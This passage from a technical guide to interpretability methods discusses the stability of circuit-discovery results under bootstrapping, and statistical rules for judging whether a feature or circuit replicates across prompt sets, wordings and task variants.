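The bootstrap avoids halving the data. The researcher draws n prompts with replacement from the original n, so some appear several times and others not at all, and reruns the circuit search on the sample. After 100 or more repetitions, the researcher compares every pair of resulting circuits. The bootstrap can also give an interval for a single number, such as a feature's difference in mean activation. The middle 95% of the values from 1,000 bootstrap samples is an approximate 95% interval. If prompts share templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, keeping each one's prompts together.

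Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to study EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt instead of using the gradient at one point. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The worker" with a singular verb. They varied the prompts by drawing bootstrap samples, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing.

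In GPT-2 small, edge scores estimated with gradients varied even more from prompt to prompt than the exact effects did, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Even averaged over 100 independent prompts, the score of such an edge would have a standard error of more than 10% of its value. Edges near the cut-off can differ by less than that, so small changes in the data determine which of them enter the circuit. The procedure for choosing edges can add to the instability. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more until they connect the input to the output, so one missing link can change the circuit's size.

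The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Individual results varied widely.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
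| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small means little, because that circuit has only one edge. The paraphrase average also leaves out the agreement task. Over the five rows with all three values, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

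### Why the bootstrap figure is so low

Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This would be odd, since a newly generated dataset also has sampling noise.

For an edge's average score, the gap can't be due to bootstrap samples containing less information. A bootstrap sample does contain only about 63% of the distinct prompts, because each prompt has a probability of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, of being left out. But if the edge's effect has variance σ² from prompt to prompt, the difference between the averages from two fresh datasets of n prompts has variance 2σ²/n, and the difference between the averages from two bootstrap samples has almost exactly the same variance.

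The repeated prompts make each bootstrap average about as noisy an estimate of the population average as an average over n/2 fresh prompts. But part of that error comes from the original sample, so all the bootstrap averages share it and it cancels when the researcher compares them. This shared error may even make bootstrap circuits slightly more alike than circuits from fresh datasets of the same size, because it pushes the same edges over the cut-off every time.

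The gap is more likely to come from differences between the datasets. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues used both a fixed dataset from earlier work and a program that generates new prompts, and the two may differ in size as well as content. The circuits' error rates also support this explanation. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets, and resampling one pool of prompts is unlikely to cause such a large difference. The paraphrased sets may also have an advantage if they reword the same examples, because they would then share some of the sampling noise.

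The low bootstrap values are still good evidence that many of these circuits depend on the sample, but they can't be ranked against those in the other two columns. A fair comparison would start from one pool of prompts, keep the number of prompts and edges fixed, and change only how the second set is made.

### A bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their results, only the one-edge circuit meets this criterion.

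A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits. With one choice of settings, the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B has seven edges, and replacing one of them lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. A circuit of 100 edges can have 11 replaced and still pass. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of the model's edges would also pass, with an index of about 0.82. Researchers should therefore report the circuit's size and the chance level along with the index.

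Meeting the overlap threshold wouldn't make a circuit faithful either. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits from newly generated datasets in Llama-3.2-1B had an average overlap index of 0.80, but their predictions differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the variation in a circuit's error alongside its overlap. The average error matters just as much, since a circuit's error can be large but vary little.

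### Reducing the noise in edge scores

If unstable circuits come partly from noisy scores, a better scoring method should make them more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measures the gradient at each step. EAP-IG averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the products.

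The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose it rises from 0 to 9 in the first of two steps and from 9 to 10 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation then changes the output by 9. EAP-IG gives a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, because it weights the two steps equally. CEAP gives the correct score, 1 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 9.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, meaning that one branch gets a larger score than another if patching it changes the output more. EAP-IG doesn't guarantee this. The proof covers only a simplified case, because real models combine their components in more complicated ways. It also addresses only the ranking's accuracy, so the ranking's stability has to be measured.

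Wu and colleagues measured stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the circuits from every pair of samples. They did this for four models, ranging from about 100 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness, so the improvement doesn't come from choosing stable but irrelevant edges. Four samples give only six overlapping pairs, so small differences between the methods aren't reliable. Wu and colleagues also ran each template separately because different templates tend to produce different circuits, so their test doesn't measure stability across templates.

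Their study also shows why a faithfulness score can be unstable even if the circuit is not. For one agreement prompt, a circuit's score was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, while most prompts with the same template had scores close to 1. Such extreme values mostly occurred on prompts where the full model's preference barely changed between the clean and corrupted versions. Faithfulness divides by that change, so a small error can produce an extreme score when the change is close to zero. If a researcher averages per-prompt scores, the bootstrap interval can depend on whether the sample includes a few such prompts. Dividing the circuit's average change by the model's average change largely avoids this.

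### Stability checks in CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library whose standard tests include rediscovery. This test reruns the search on different random samples from the same task and reports the average Jaccard index. It also computes the Spearman rank correlation between the component scores, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. With EAP-IG and three samples each, six models had Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92 on IOI and greater-than.

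These values look much better than those of Méloux and colleagues, but the circuits are made of whole components and can be very large. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit keeps 371 of 528 attention heads and MLP blocks. Two random selections of that size would share about 261 components and have an index of 0.54. The observed index of 0.83 means that the circuits shared about 337. This is clearly better than chance, but the overlap covers only about 64% of the distance from the chance level to a perfect score. The chance level may differ between models. A sample printout for GPT-2 small lists a circuit of 46 out of 156 components, and the chance level for a circuit of that size would be only 0.17.

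The library also has an optional test for researchers who want to use a circuit to change a model, for example by removing the components outside it. The test repeats both the search and the intervention, then measures how much the effect varies. This is often more useful than comparing components, because two circuits with different components may lead to equally good pruned models. Seth and colleagues haven't yet reported results from this test, and they acknowledge that the ordinary stability test has little statistical power with three samples.

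### Stability selection

A researcher can't tell from an average overlap which edges to trust. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann's 2010 paper *Stability Selection* offers a way to identify them. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each half the size of the full set, and runs the search on each one. The researcher then keeps only the edges that appear in a large share of the resulting circuits, with a cut-off typically between 60% and 90%.

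Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a limit on the number of mistakes. If each search selects q of E edges on average and the cut-off is π, the expected number of irrelevant edges in the final selection is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)E).

With 200 edges per search and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the limit is about 1.5 edges at a cut-off of 90% and about 6 at a cut-off of 60%.

The guarantee holds only if the search does at least as well as random guessing and every irrelevant edge is equally likely to be selected by chance. The second condition is doubtful for circuits, because some components vary much more in activity than others, so their edges have noisier scores. It is also unclear which edges count as irrelevant when nearly all have some small effect. The limit is therefore better treated as a rough guide, but the selection frequencies are useful even without it.

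Méloux and colleagues report how often each edge appeared across 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, although they varied the method's settings as well as the prompts. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, 17 appeared in more than 60% of them, and seven in more than 70%. The circuits therefore seem to share a small core of edges, while the other edges vary from circuit to circuit.

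That core may not be a working circuit. If two edges have nearly equal scores and each circuit has room for only one of them, each may appear in only half the circuits, so a 60% cut-off drops both even if the model needs one of them. The remaining edges may not connect the input to the output. A researcher who uses stability selection still has to measure the faithfulness of the final selection, preferably on prompts not used to make it.

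### Biases that both halves share

Split-half and bootstrap checks measure how much a result varies between samples from one pool of prompts. Like any random split, they can't detect a bias that affects the whole pool.

Such a bias can even make a finding look more reliable. Let B be the variance across edges that comes from peculiarities of the pool, and suppose it is unrelated to the true effects. The expected correlation between the halves is then

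(T + B) / (T + B + N).

If T and N are both 1 and there is no bias (B = 0), the correlation between the halves is 0.5. Raising B to 3 increases it to 0.8 but makes the scores a worse guide to the true effects. With B at 3 and unlimited prompts from this pool, the correlation between the halves would approach 1, but the scores would correlate at only 0.5 with the true effects.

Both halves also share the search method, so a split-half check doesn't test whether another method would find the same circuit. In *Judge Circuits*, the circuits that Qwen2.5-7B uses to judge whether one sentence follows from another had a split-half index of 0.62. When the study compared the usual gradient-based method with one that tests and removes edges one at a time, the index for this model was only about 0.03. That comparison used ten prompt pairs, so noise accounts for some of the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues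 found a similar effect when they changed two settings of EAP-IG on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had an index of 0.086 with their reference circuit, compared with an average of 0.33 between bootstrap circuits.

Splitting by template exposes some of the shared bias. If the index is 0.8 with a random split but 0.4 with a split by template, using halves of the same size, many of the edges depend on the templates. This split can't expose bias from anything common to all the templates, such as the way the researcher corrupts the prompts, because both halves still share it.

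## Deciding whether a second prompt set confirms the first

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for legal language on one set of prompts and measures it again on a second set with new templates. The second result will always differ somewhat from the first, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding whether it confirms the finding. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 measures that other sciences use for agreement between studies and concluded that no single one is best, because the right choice depends on the question.

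### Significant in both sets

The most common rule requires a significant effect in the same direction in both sets. Heyard and colleagues cite a review in which 44 of 50 psychology replication studies judged success by significance. US drug regulators have a similar requirement. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) describes it as two independent trials that each reach a one-sided p-value of 0.025. If a drug does nothing, the probability that both trials pass is 0.025², or one in 1,600.

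Requiring an effect to pass a significance test in every prompt set often rejects real effects. A test's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. With 80% power in each set, a true effect passes two independent sets 64% of the time, three sets 51% of the time and five sets 33% of the time. Adding prompt sets therefore makes a true finding more likely to fail, even though the total evidence for it grows. For a true effect to have an 80% chance of passing all three sets, each test needs about 93% power.

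A set of five templates can't pass at 0.025, because flipping the signs of whole templates can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031. Six templates can reach 1/64, or about 0.016.

Held, Pawel and Micheloud (2024), in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, point out that the fixed cut-off also passes p-values of 0.024 and 0.024 but fails 0.026 and 0.001, which are stronger evidence. They suggest adding the two p-values and requiring a sum of at most 0.035. If neither set has an effect, the two p-values are like the coordinates of a random point in a unit square. The points whose coordinates add up to less than s form a triangle of area s²/2, which is about 0.025² when s is 0.035. The overall error rate is therefore about the same as before, but 0.026 and 0.001 now pass and the two values of 0.024 fail. A stricter version allows for bias in the original study by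 counting the second p-value double and requiring a total of at most 0.05.

The gain in power is modest. In Held's simulations, where each of two trials had 90% power, the chance of success rose from 81% to 84%. If the first p-value comes from a search through thousands of features, the researcher must correct it for that search before adding the second p-value to it.

### When only one result is significant

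Suppose the feature's difference in mean activation between legal and non-legal prompts is 0.60 in the first set and 0.25 in the second, each with a standard error of 0.15. The first estimate is 4 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.7, which gives the second a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. Many researchers would therefore report that the finding failed to replicate.

But the two estimates don't differ significantly from each other. Their difference is 0.35, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21, and its p-value is also about 0.10. Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in general in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, and it applies even when the p-values aren't close to 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that if two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, their estimates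 differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

Researchers often mistakenly infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in leading journals and found 79 that made this mistake and 78 that compared two effects correctly. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by concluding that a feature responds to law in statutes but not in contracts because only the statutes gave a significant result.

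The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the effects are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.77, so the feature might work equally well on both sets or not at all on the second. The study needs more templates to distinguish these possibilities.

If the first estimate came from a search, it deserves extra suspicion, because the best of 16,000 noise features would average about 4 standard errors too. Pooling the two sets gives an average of 0.425 with a standard error of 0.106 and a p-value of about 0.00006. This p-value overstates the evidence, because nearly all of the pooled result's strength comes from the set used to choose the feature. Even if the feature were pure noise, the pooled estimate would be about 2.8 standard errors on average, for a p-value of 0.005. Only the second set provides evidence unaffected by the search, and its p-value is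 0.10.

An inflated first estimate also leads researchers to make the second prompt set too small. To have 80% power for an effect of 0.60, a researcher needs a standard error of about 0.21. If the true effect is 0.30, that design has only 29% power, and reaching 80% would take four times as many independent prompts. A researcher who plans for half the first estimate, or for the smallest effect that would matter, is less likely to mistake a null result caused by too few prompts for a failed replication.

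### An effect in one set or in every set

Ronald Fisher's method for combining p-values tests whether there is an effect in at least one set. For two sets, the researcher multiplies the p-values to get k, and the combined p-value is

k × (1 − ln k).

With one-sided p-values of 0.0001 and 0.4, their product k is 0.00004 and the combined p-value is about 0.0004. This is strong evidence of an effect in at least one prompt set, but it comes entirely from the first set.

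To claim an effect in both sets, the researcher has to use the larger p-value, which is 0.4. If the second set has no effect, its p-value will be 0.4 or less 40% of the time, regardless of the first set's result. The combined p-value of 0.0004 supports only the weaker claim that at least one set has an effect. If a paper reports only "combined p < 0.001", readers may mistakenly conclude that both sets do.

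Held and colleagues calculated how often each method would declare success if the first study were strong and the second had no effect. The table shows their results, with every method set to the same overall error rate of one in 1,600 when neither study has an effect. Pooling here means averaging two studies of equal size.

| Method | First p = 0.001 | First p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in both | 2.5% | 2.5% |
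| Sum of p-values | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Pooling | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Fisher's method | 5.8% | 58.1% |

If the first p-value is below about 0.00006, the two studies pass Fisher's method whatever the second p-value is. Pooling has the most statistical power when both prompt sets have the same true effect, but a replication is supposed to test that assumption.

With more than two sets, a researcher may want to claim an effect in most of them. Benjamini and Heller developed a test for this in 2008. Its null hypothesis, the partial conjunction hypothesis, is that fewer than u of the n sets have an effect. The simplest version sorts the p-values and takes the u-th smallest, p₍ᵤ₎. The p-value for "at least u of n" is then

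(n − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and u − 1 sets have an effect, the most it allows. The other n − u + 1 sets have none, so p₍ᵤ₎ can be small only if at least one of them has a small p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying p₍ᵤ₎ by n − u + 1.

Suppose six prompt sets give p-values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.4. The p-value for an effect in at least four sets is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, for at least five it is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, and for all six it is 0.4. The researcher can claim an effect in at least four of the six sets, though the test doesn't identify which four. This summary seems fairer than "failed to replicate in one of six sets" and more informative than the result of Fisher's method.

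The researcher should fix u in advance or report the largest u that passes, and state that the claim allows exceptions. Held argues against requiring only two significant trials out of three because the third can be completely unconvincing. In his simulations, the results met this rule up to 47% of the time when one trial had no effect and the other two had real ones. That is a serious error rate if every trial has to be convincing, but the result is correct if the claim is only that at least two of the three trials have real effects.

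Researchers who search through many features need a further correction. *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) deals with this problem, which geneticists face when they screen thousands of variants across several studies. If a researcher tests 16,000 noise features at the 0.05 level in two independent sets, about 40 will pass in both. If another 1,000 features have a strong effect in the first set only, about 50 of those will also pass in both.

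### Prediction intervals

Instead of testing each set against zero, a researcher can ask whether the second estimate is about where the first one would lead us to expect it. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂, and both sets have the same true effect, the second estimate should fall within

first estimate ± 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

For the legal feature, the 95% prediction interval for the second estimate runs from 0.18 to 1.02. The second estimate is 0.25, which lies inside the interval, so the two results are consistent. With these formulas, this check is equivalent to testing the difference between the two estimates.

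Heyard and colleagues note that some large projects instead checked whether one study's confidence interval contained the other's estimate, which doesn't account for the noise in that other estimate. The first set's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.89, so it would exclude an estimate of 0.25. When the standard errors are equal, an effect that is truly the same in both sets fails this check about 17% of the time.

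The share of findings that count as replicated can depend heavily on whether the criterion is significance or a prediction interval. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, 36% of the studies replicated when judged by significance. *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016) reanalysed the results and found that 77% of the new estimates lay inside the 95% prediction interval. It also warns that imprecise original studies have such wide intervals that a new estimate inside them may be little evidence that an effect exists. If both standard errors in the legal example were 0.40, the interval would run from −0.51 to 1.71, and a second estimate of zero would count as consistent with the first.

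Adding prompts to the second set can't fully fix this. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, give versions of the interval for unequal sample sizes, and the first study's noise limits how narrow these can be. Even with unlimited new prompts, the interval for the legal feature could be no narrower than 0.31 to 0.89.

Selection causes the opposite problem by centring the interval too high. If the true effect is 0.30 and the search inflated the estimate to 0.60, the second estimate will fall below the interval about a fifth of the time. The method works best when the first estimate comes from prompts that played no part in choosing the feature, which in practice means comparing two test sets and leaving out the discovery set.

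### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't establish that a feature has no effect on the second set. To argue that it has none, the researcher first has to name the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before seeing the results. For the legal feature this might be 0.20, perhaps because ablation experiments showed that smaller activations hardly change the model's output.

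An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against −0.20 and one against 0.20. At the 0.05 level, both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The second set is inconclusive. Its interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.50, so the researcher can't call the effect negligible. They also can't claim that it exceeds 0.20, because the estimate of 0.25 is only a third of a standard error above that limit.

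An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 would be a convincing failure to replicate, because its 90% interval, from −0.06 to 0.10, rules out any effect worth caring about. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true effect is zero, the standard error has to fall from 0.15 to about 0.07, which takes nearly five times as many independent prompts. Most of the failed replications that researchers report on small prompt sets probably don't rule out an effect worth caring about.

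When no natural threshold exists, the small telescopes method derives one from the first study's design. As Heyard and colleagues describe it, the researcher finds the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, and declares failure if the new estimate is significantly smaller. In the legal example that effect is about 0.23, so a second estimate of 0.25 does not count as a failure. The threshold depends on how many prompts the first researcher used, which is unrelated to how much activation it takes to affect the model, so a threshold based on ablation is better when available.

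Researchers can also apply an equivalence test to the difference between the two estimates. The correspondence test, another of the 50 measures, combines an equivalence test with an ordinary test for a difference. It has four possible verdicts: equivalent, different, different by a trivial amount, and indeterminate. The estimates of 0.60 and 0.25 are indeterminate with a margin of 0.20, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from about 0.00 to 0.70. Allowing an indeterminate verdict is an improvement here, because two modest prompt sets will often provide too little evidence to decide.

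### Estimating how much the effect varies between sets

All these rules treat the tested prompt sets as the only ones of interest, but a claim that a finding recurs is usually about many sets that nobody has written yet. A multilevel model treats the tested sets as a sample from that larger collection. Each set j has its own true effect θⱼ, and these effects vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ. The estimate from each set is θⱼ plus sampling noise. Statisticians call this approach a random-effects meta-analysis when they use it to combine results from several studies.

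Suppose a researcher measures the legal feature on eight new prompt sets, each with its own templates. The estimates average 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each has a standard error of 0.10. Their variance is 0.04, of which sampling noise accounts for 0.01. The remaining 0.03 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.17.

The 95% interval for the average effect runs from 0.17 to 0.51, which is good evidence that the feature responds to legal language on average. The interval for the true effect in one further set is much wider, from about −0.10 to 0.78. If the effects follow a bell curve with these values of μ and τ, about 97% of sets have a positive effect and about 79% have one above 0.20, large enough to be noticeable. The second percentage is close to what people want to know when they ask whether a feature recurs, and none of the pass-or-fail rules can provide it.

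Papers often report I² instead of τ. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that exceeds what sampling noise would produce, and here it is 75%. It is a poor measure of how consistent a feature is, because it also depends on the number of prompts in each set. If larger prompt sets halved every standard error and the true effects stayed the same, I² would rise to about 92% while τ remained at 0.17.

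The model needs a fair number of sets. With the original two estimates, 0.60 and 0.25, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to nearly 8, which is too wide to be useful. With eight sets, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.39. The calculation should exclude the discovery set because its inflated estimate would raise both the average and the apparent variation. The eight sets also have to resemble a sample from the population in the claim. If one author wrote them all, they may resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's prompts.

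### Many splits of one pool

A researcher with only one pool of prompts can split it at random, search one half for a finding and test it on the other. But another random split could give a very different answer, a problem Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call a "p-value lottery" in *p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2009). They repeat the split many times and combine the results.

For each split, the researcher selects features on one half and tests them on the other. To correct for multiple tests, they multiply each selected feature's p-value by the number of features selected. They give every unselected feature a p-value of 1. After 100 splits, each feature has 100 p-values. The simplest combined p-value is twice their median, so a median of 0.02 gives 0.04. A feature selected in fewer than half of the splits has a median of 1 and can't pass.

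Doubling the median p-value allows for any dependence between the splits. Suppose a feature has no effect. In each split, its p-value is 0.025 or less at most 2.5% of the time, so averaged across datasets, at most 2.5% of splits give such a value. If at least half of the splits did so in more than 5% of datasets, that average would exceed 2.5%. Twice the median is therefore 0.05 or less in at most 5% of datasets.

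Meinshausen and colleagues also let the researcher use whichever quantile gives the best result, from the 5th percentile upwards, if the p-value is then multiplied by about 4. In their simulations and real examples, combining splits found more true effects and selected fewer noise variables than using a single split. They assume in their proof that the search half keeps every variable with a real effect, because their regression tests each variable with the others held fixed. Testing one feature's activation at a time doesn't require that assumption.

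A hundred splits of one prompt pool don't count as a hundred replications, because their results are not independent. Every prompt appears in the test half of about 50 splits, and any two test halves share about half their prompts. Suppose a feature's p-value is 0.2 in every split. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, would combine the hundred values into a p-value of about one in ten million. Twice the median, which doesn't assume independence, is 0.4. Running more splits reduces the variation from how the pool is divided, but not the variation from which prompts are in the pool. If the pool contains ten templates, the evidence comes from only those ten, however many splits are run.

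### Choosing the rule

The researcher should choose the rule before looking at the second set, because the rules often disagree. For the estimates of 0.60 and 0.25, pooling, Fisher's method and the prediction interval would all support a claim that the finding replicated, but requiring significance in both sets would not, so a researcher who chose the rule afterwards could report either result.

With one discovery set and one test set, it is most useful to report the test set's estimate and its interval alongside the smallest effect that would matter. With eight or more test sets, the multilevel model comes closest to testing what researchers usually mean when they claim that a finding recurs. The other rules suit narrower claims.

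| Claim | Rule |
|---|---|
| The chosen feature has an effect on the second set | Test on the second set alone, corrected for the number of features tested there |
| There is an effect in at least one set | Fisher's method |
| There is an effect in every named set | The largest p-value |
| There is an effect in at least u of n named sets | Partial conjunction test |
| Two estimates are consistent | Prediction interval, with neither set used for selection |
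| The effect on the second set is negligible | Equivalence test |
| The effect is usual in sets nobody has tried | Multilevel model |
| The effect exists in the population behind one pool | Combined p-values from many splits |

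## Testing on new wordings, templates and kinds of text

Rules for comparing two results assume that both prompt sets test the same claim, which is doubtful when the second set contains a different kind of text. Suppose a feature identified in statutes as representing legal language stays inactive on courtroom dialogue from novels. The original finding may be false, it may hold only for statutes, or the model may represent legal language in dialogue some other way. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

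### One neuron, a different concept in each dataset

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A neuron's top sentences in one collection would share a clear theme, which made the neuron seem to encode a single concept, but its top sentences in another collection would share a different and equally clear theme. The same happened with directions in BERT's activations.

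Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The other cause was that common text collections each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

Randomly splitting one collection of text can confirm a wrong interpretation, because both halves contain the same kind of text. Imagine a neuron that responds to formal disagreement. The sentences that activate it most might all come from dissents in court opinions, and from appeals against a referee in sports reports. A researcher who has only court opinions will call it a legal neuron, and testing on held-out court opinions won't reveal the mistake. In this example the two themes belong to one broader concept, but they could also have been unrelated, and the top sentences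 alone wouldn't show which.

### Goodfire's neuron audits

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that apparent mixtures are mostly offshoots of that job. The newsletter thezvi quotes his example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in both. Either neuron would seem to change its meaning from one dataset to the next.

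The essay relies partly on two audits. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. The second audit covered Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, and counted "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron's activity can go up or down, and each direction is a pole. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

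The coverage includes how Cammarata sampled neurons for GPT-2 XL, but not what text he ran through either model or whether he named neurons on one set of texts and checked the names on another. These missing details matter more than the number of neurons. With 500 neurons chosen at random, the 95% interval for the 70% figure is narrow, about 66% to 74%, but it accounts only for the choice of neurons, not the choice of text. If all the text came from one kind of source, the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described could affect all 500 neurons.

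Checking a description on separate text is especially important when the interpreter is looking for a unifying idea, because a general enough description will fit almost any list of examples. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata's best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which he reinterprets as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are good evidence if he chose the pictures after settling on the description, but the coverage doesn't report which came first.

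Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper. For a convincing check, researchers would settle each neuron's description using one kind of text, such as books, and then use it to predict the neuron's activity on forum posts, program code and text in other languages. They would have to write new text to test some neurons. For example, one neuron he describes tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and few test sets will contain that situation by chance.

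### Prompt families within the indirect object task

Circuits can also change with the kind of prompt, even within a task as narrow as IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the first of the two names. Researchers call this order ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", Mary comes second, and the order is BABA.

Most methods average each edge's score over many prompts, which hides differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They began with the components that directly affect the score of the right name. They split the input to each attention head in this group into contributions from earlier components, and ranked the contributions by how much each raised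 the head's attention to the token it had attended to. They then removed contributions from the top of the ranking until that attention fell below a threshold. They call the removed contributions signals and made them edges of the circuit. They then repeated the procedure for the earlier heads that these signals came from.

They then grouped the circuits by overlap, using prompts with 15 wordings in both name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. New wordings would therefore be a much harder test for a circuit in Pythia-160M than for one in GPT-2 small, which a researcher couldn't have predicted from the task alone.

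In GPT-2 small, the two clusters share many heads, including a name mover head that copies the answer to the end of the sentence. But this head receives very different signals in the two cases. For BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the right name with a signal that Franco and colleagues' software describes as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would not help with ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first. For those prompts, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading text in which each signal was strong, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. Of the GPT-2 small signals, 63% had descriptions that fitted those texts significantly better than random ones.

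They found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used the same components in each language, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (r = 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare. A claim that a model uses "similar circuits" in several languages, like the one about Claude 3.5 Haiku, could therefore be true of the components but not of the signals that pass between them.

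### Running a circuit on other variants of its task

A circuit may still be useful on the other prompts even when the signals differ. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how well a circuit from one variant of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, a prompt lists what is in several boxes and asks about one of them. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. Variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or vocabulary (names such as Mary or labels such as "Person X").

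Each variant had 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges. Let Cᵢ be the circuit found on variant i, Dⱼ the test prompts of variant j, and f the faithfulness. The shortfall when the circuit moves from i to j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

The formula compares two circuits on the same test prompts, so the circuit found on a different variant isn't penalized when the test variant is hard for every circuit. The tests covered only variants that differed in one respect, and each comparison was run in both directions. This gave 136 pairs across three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

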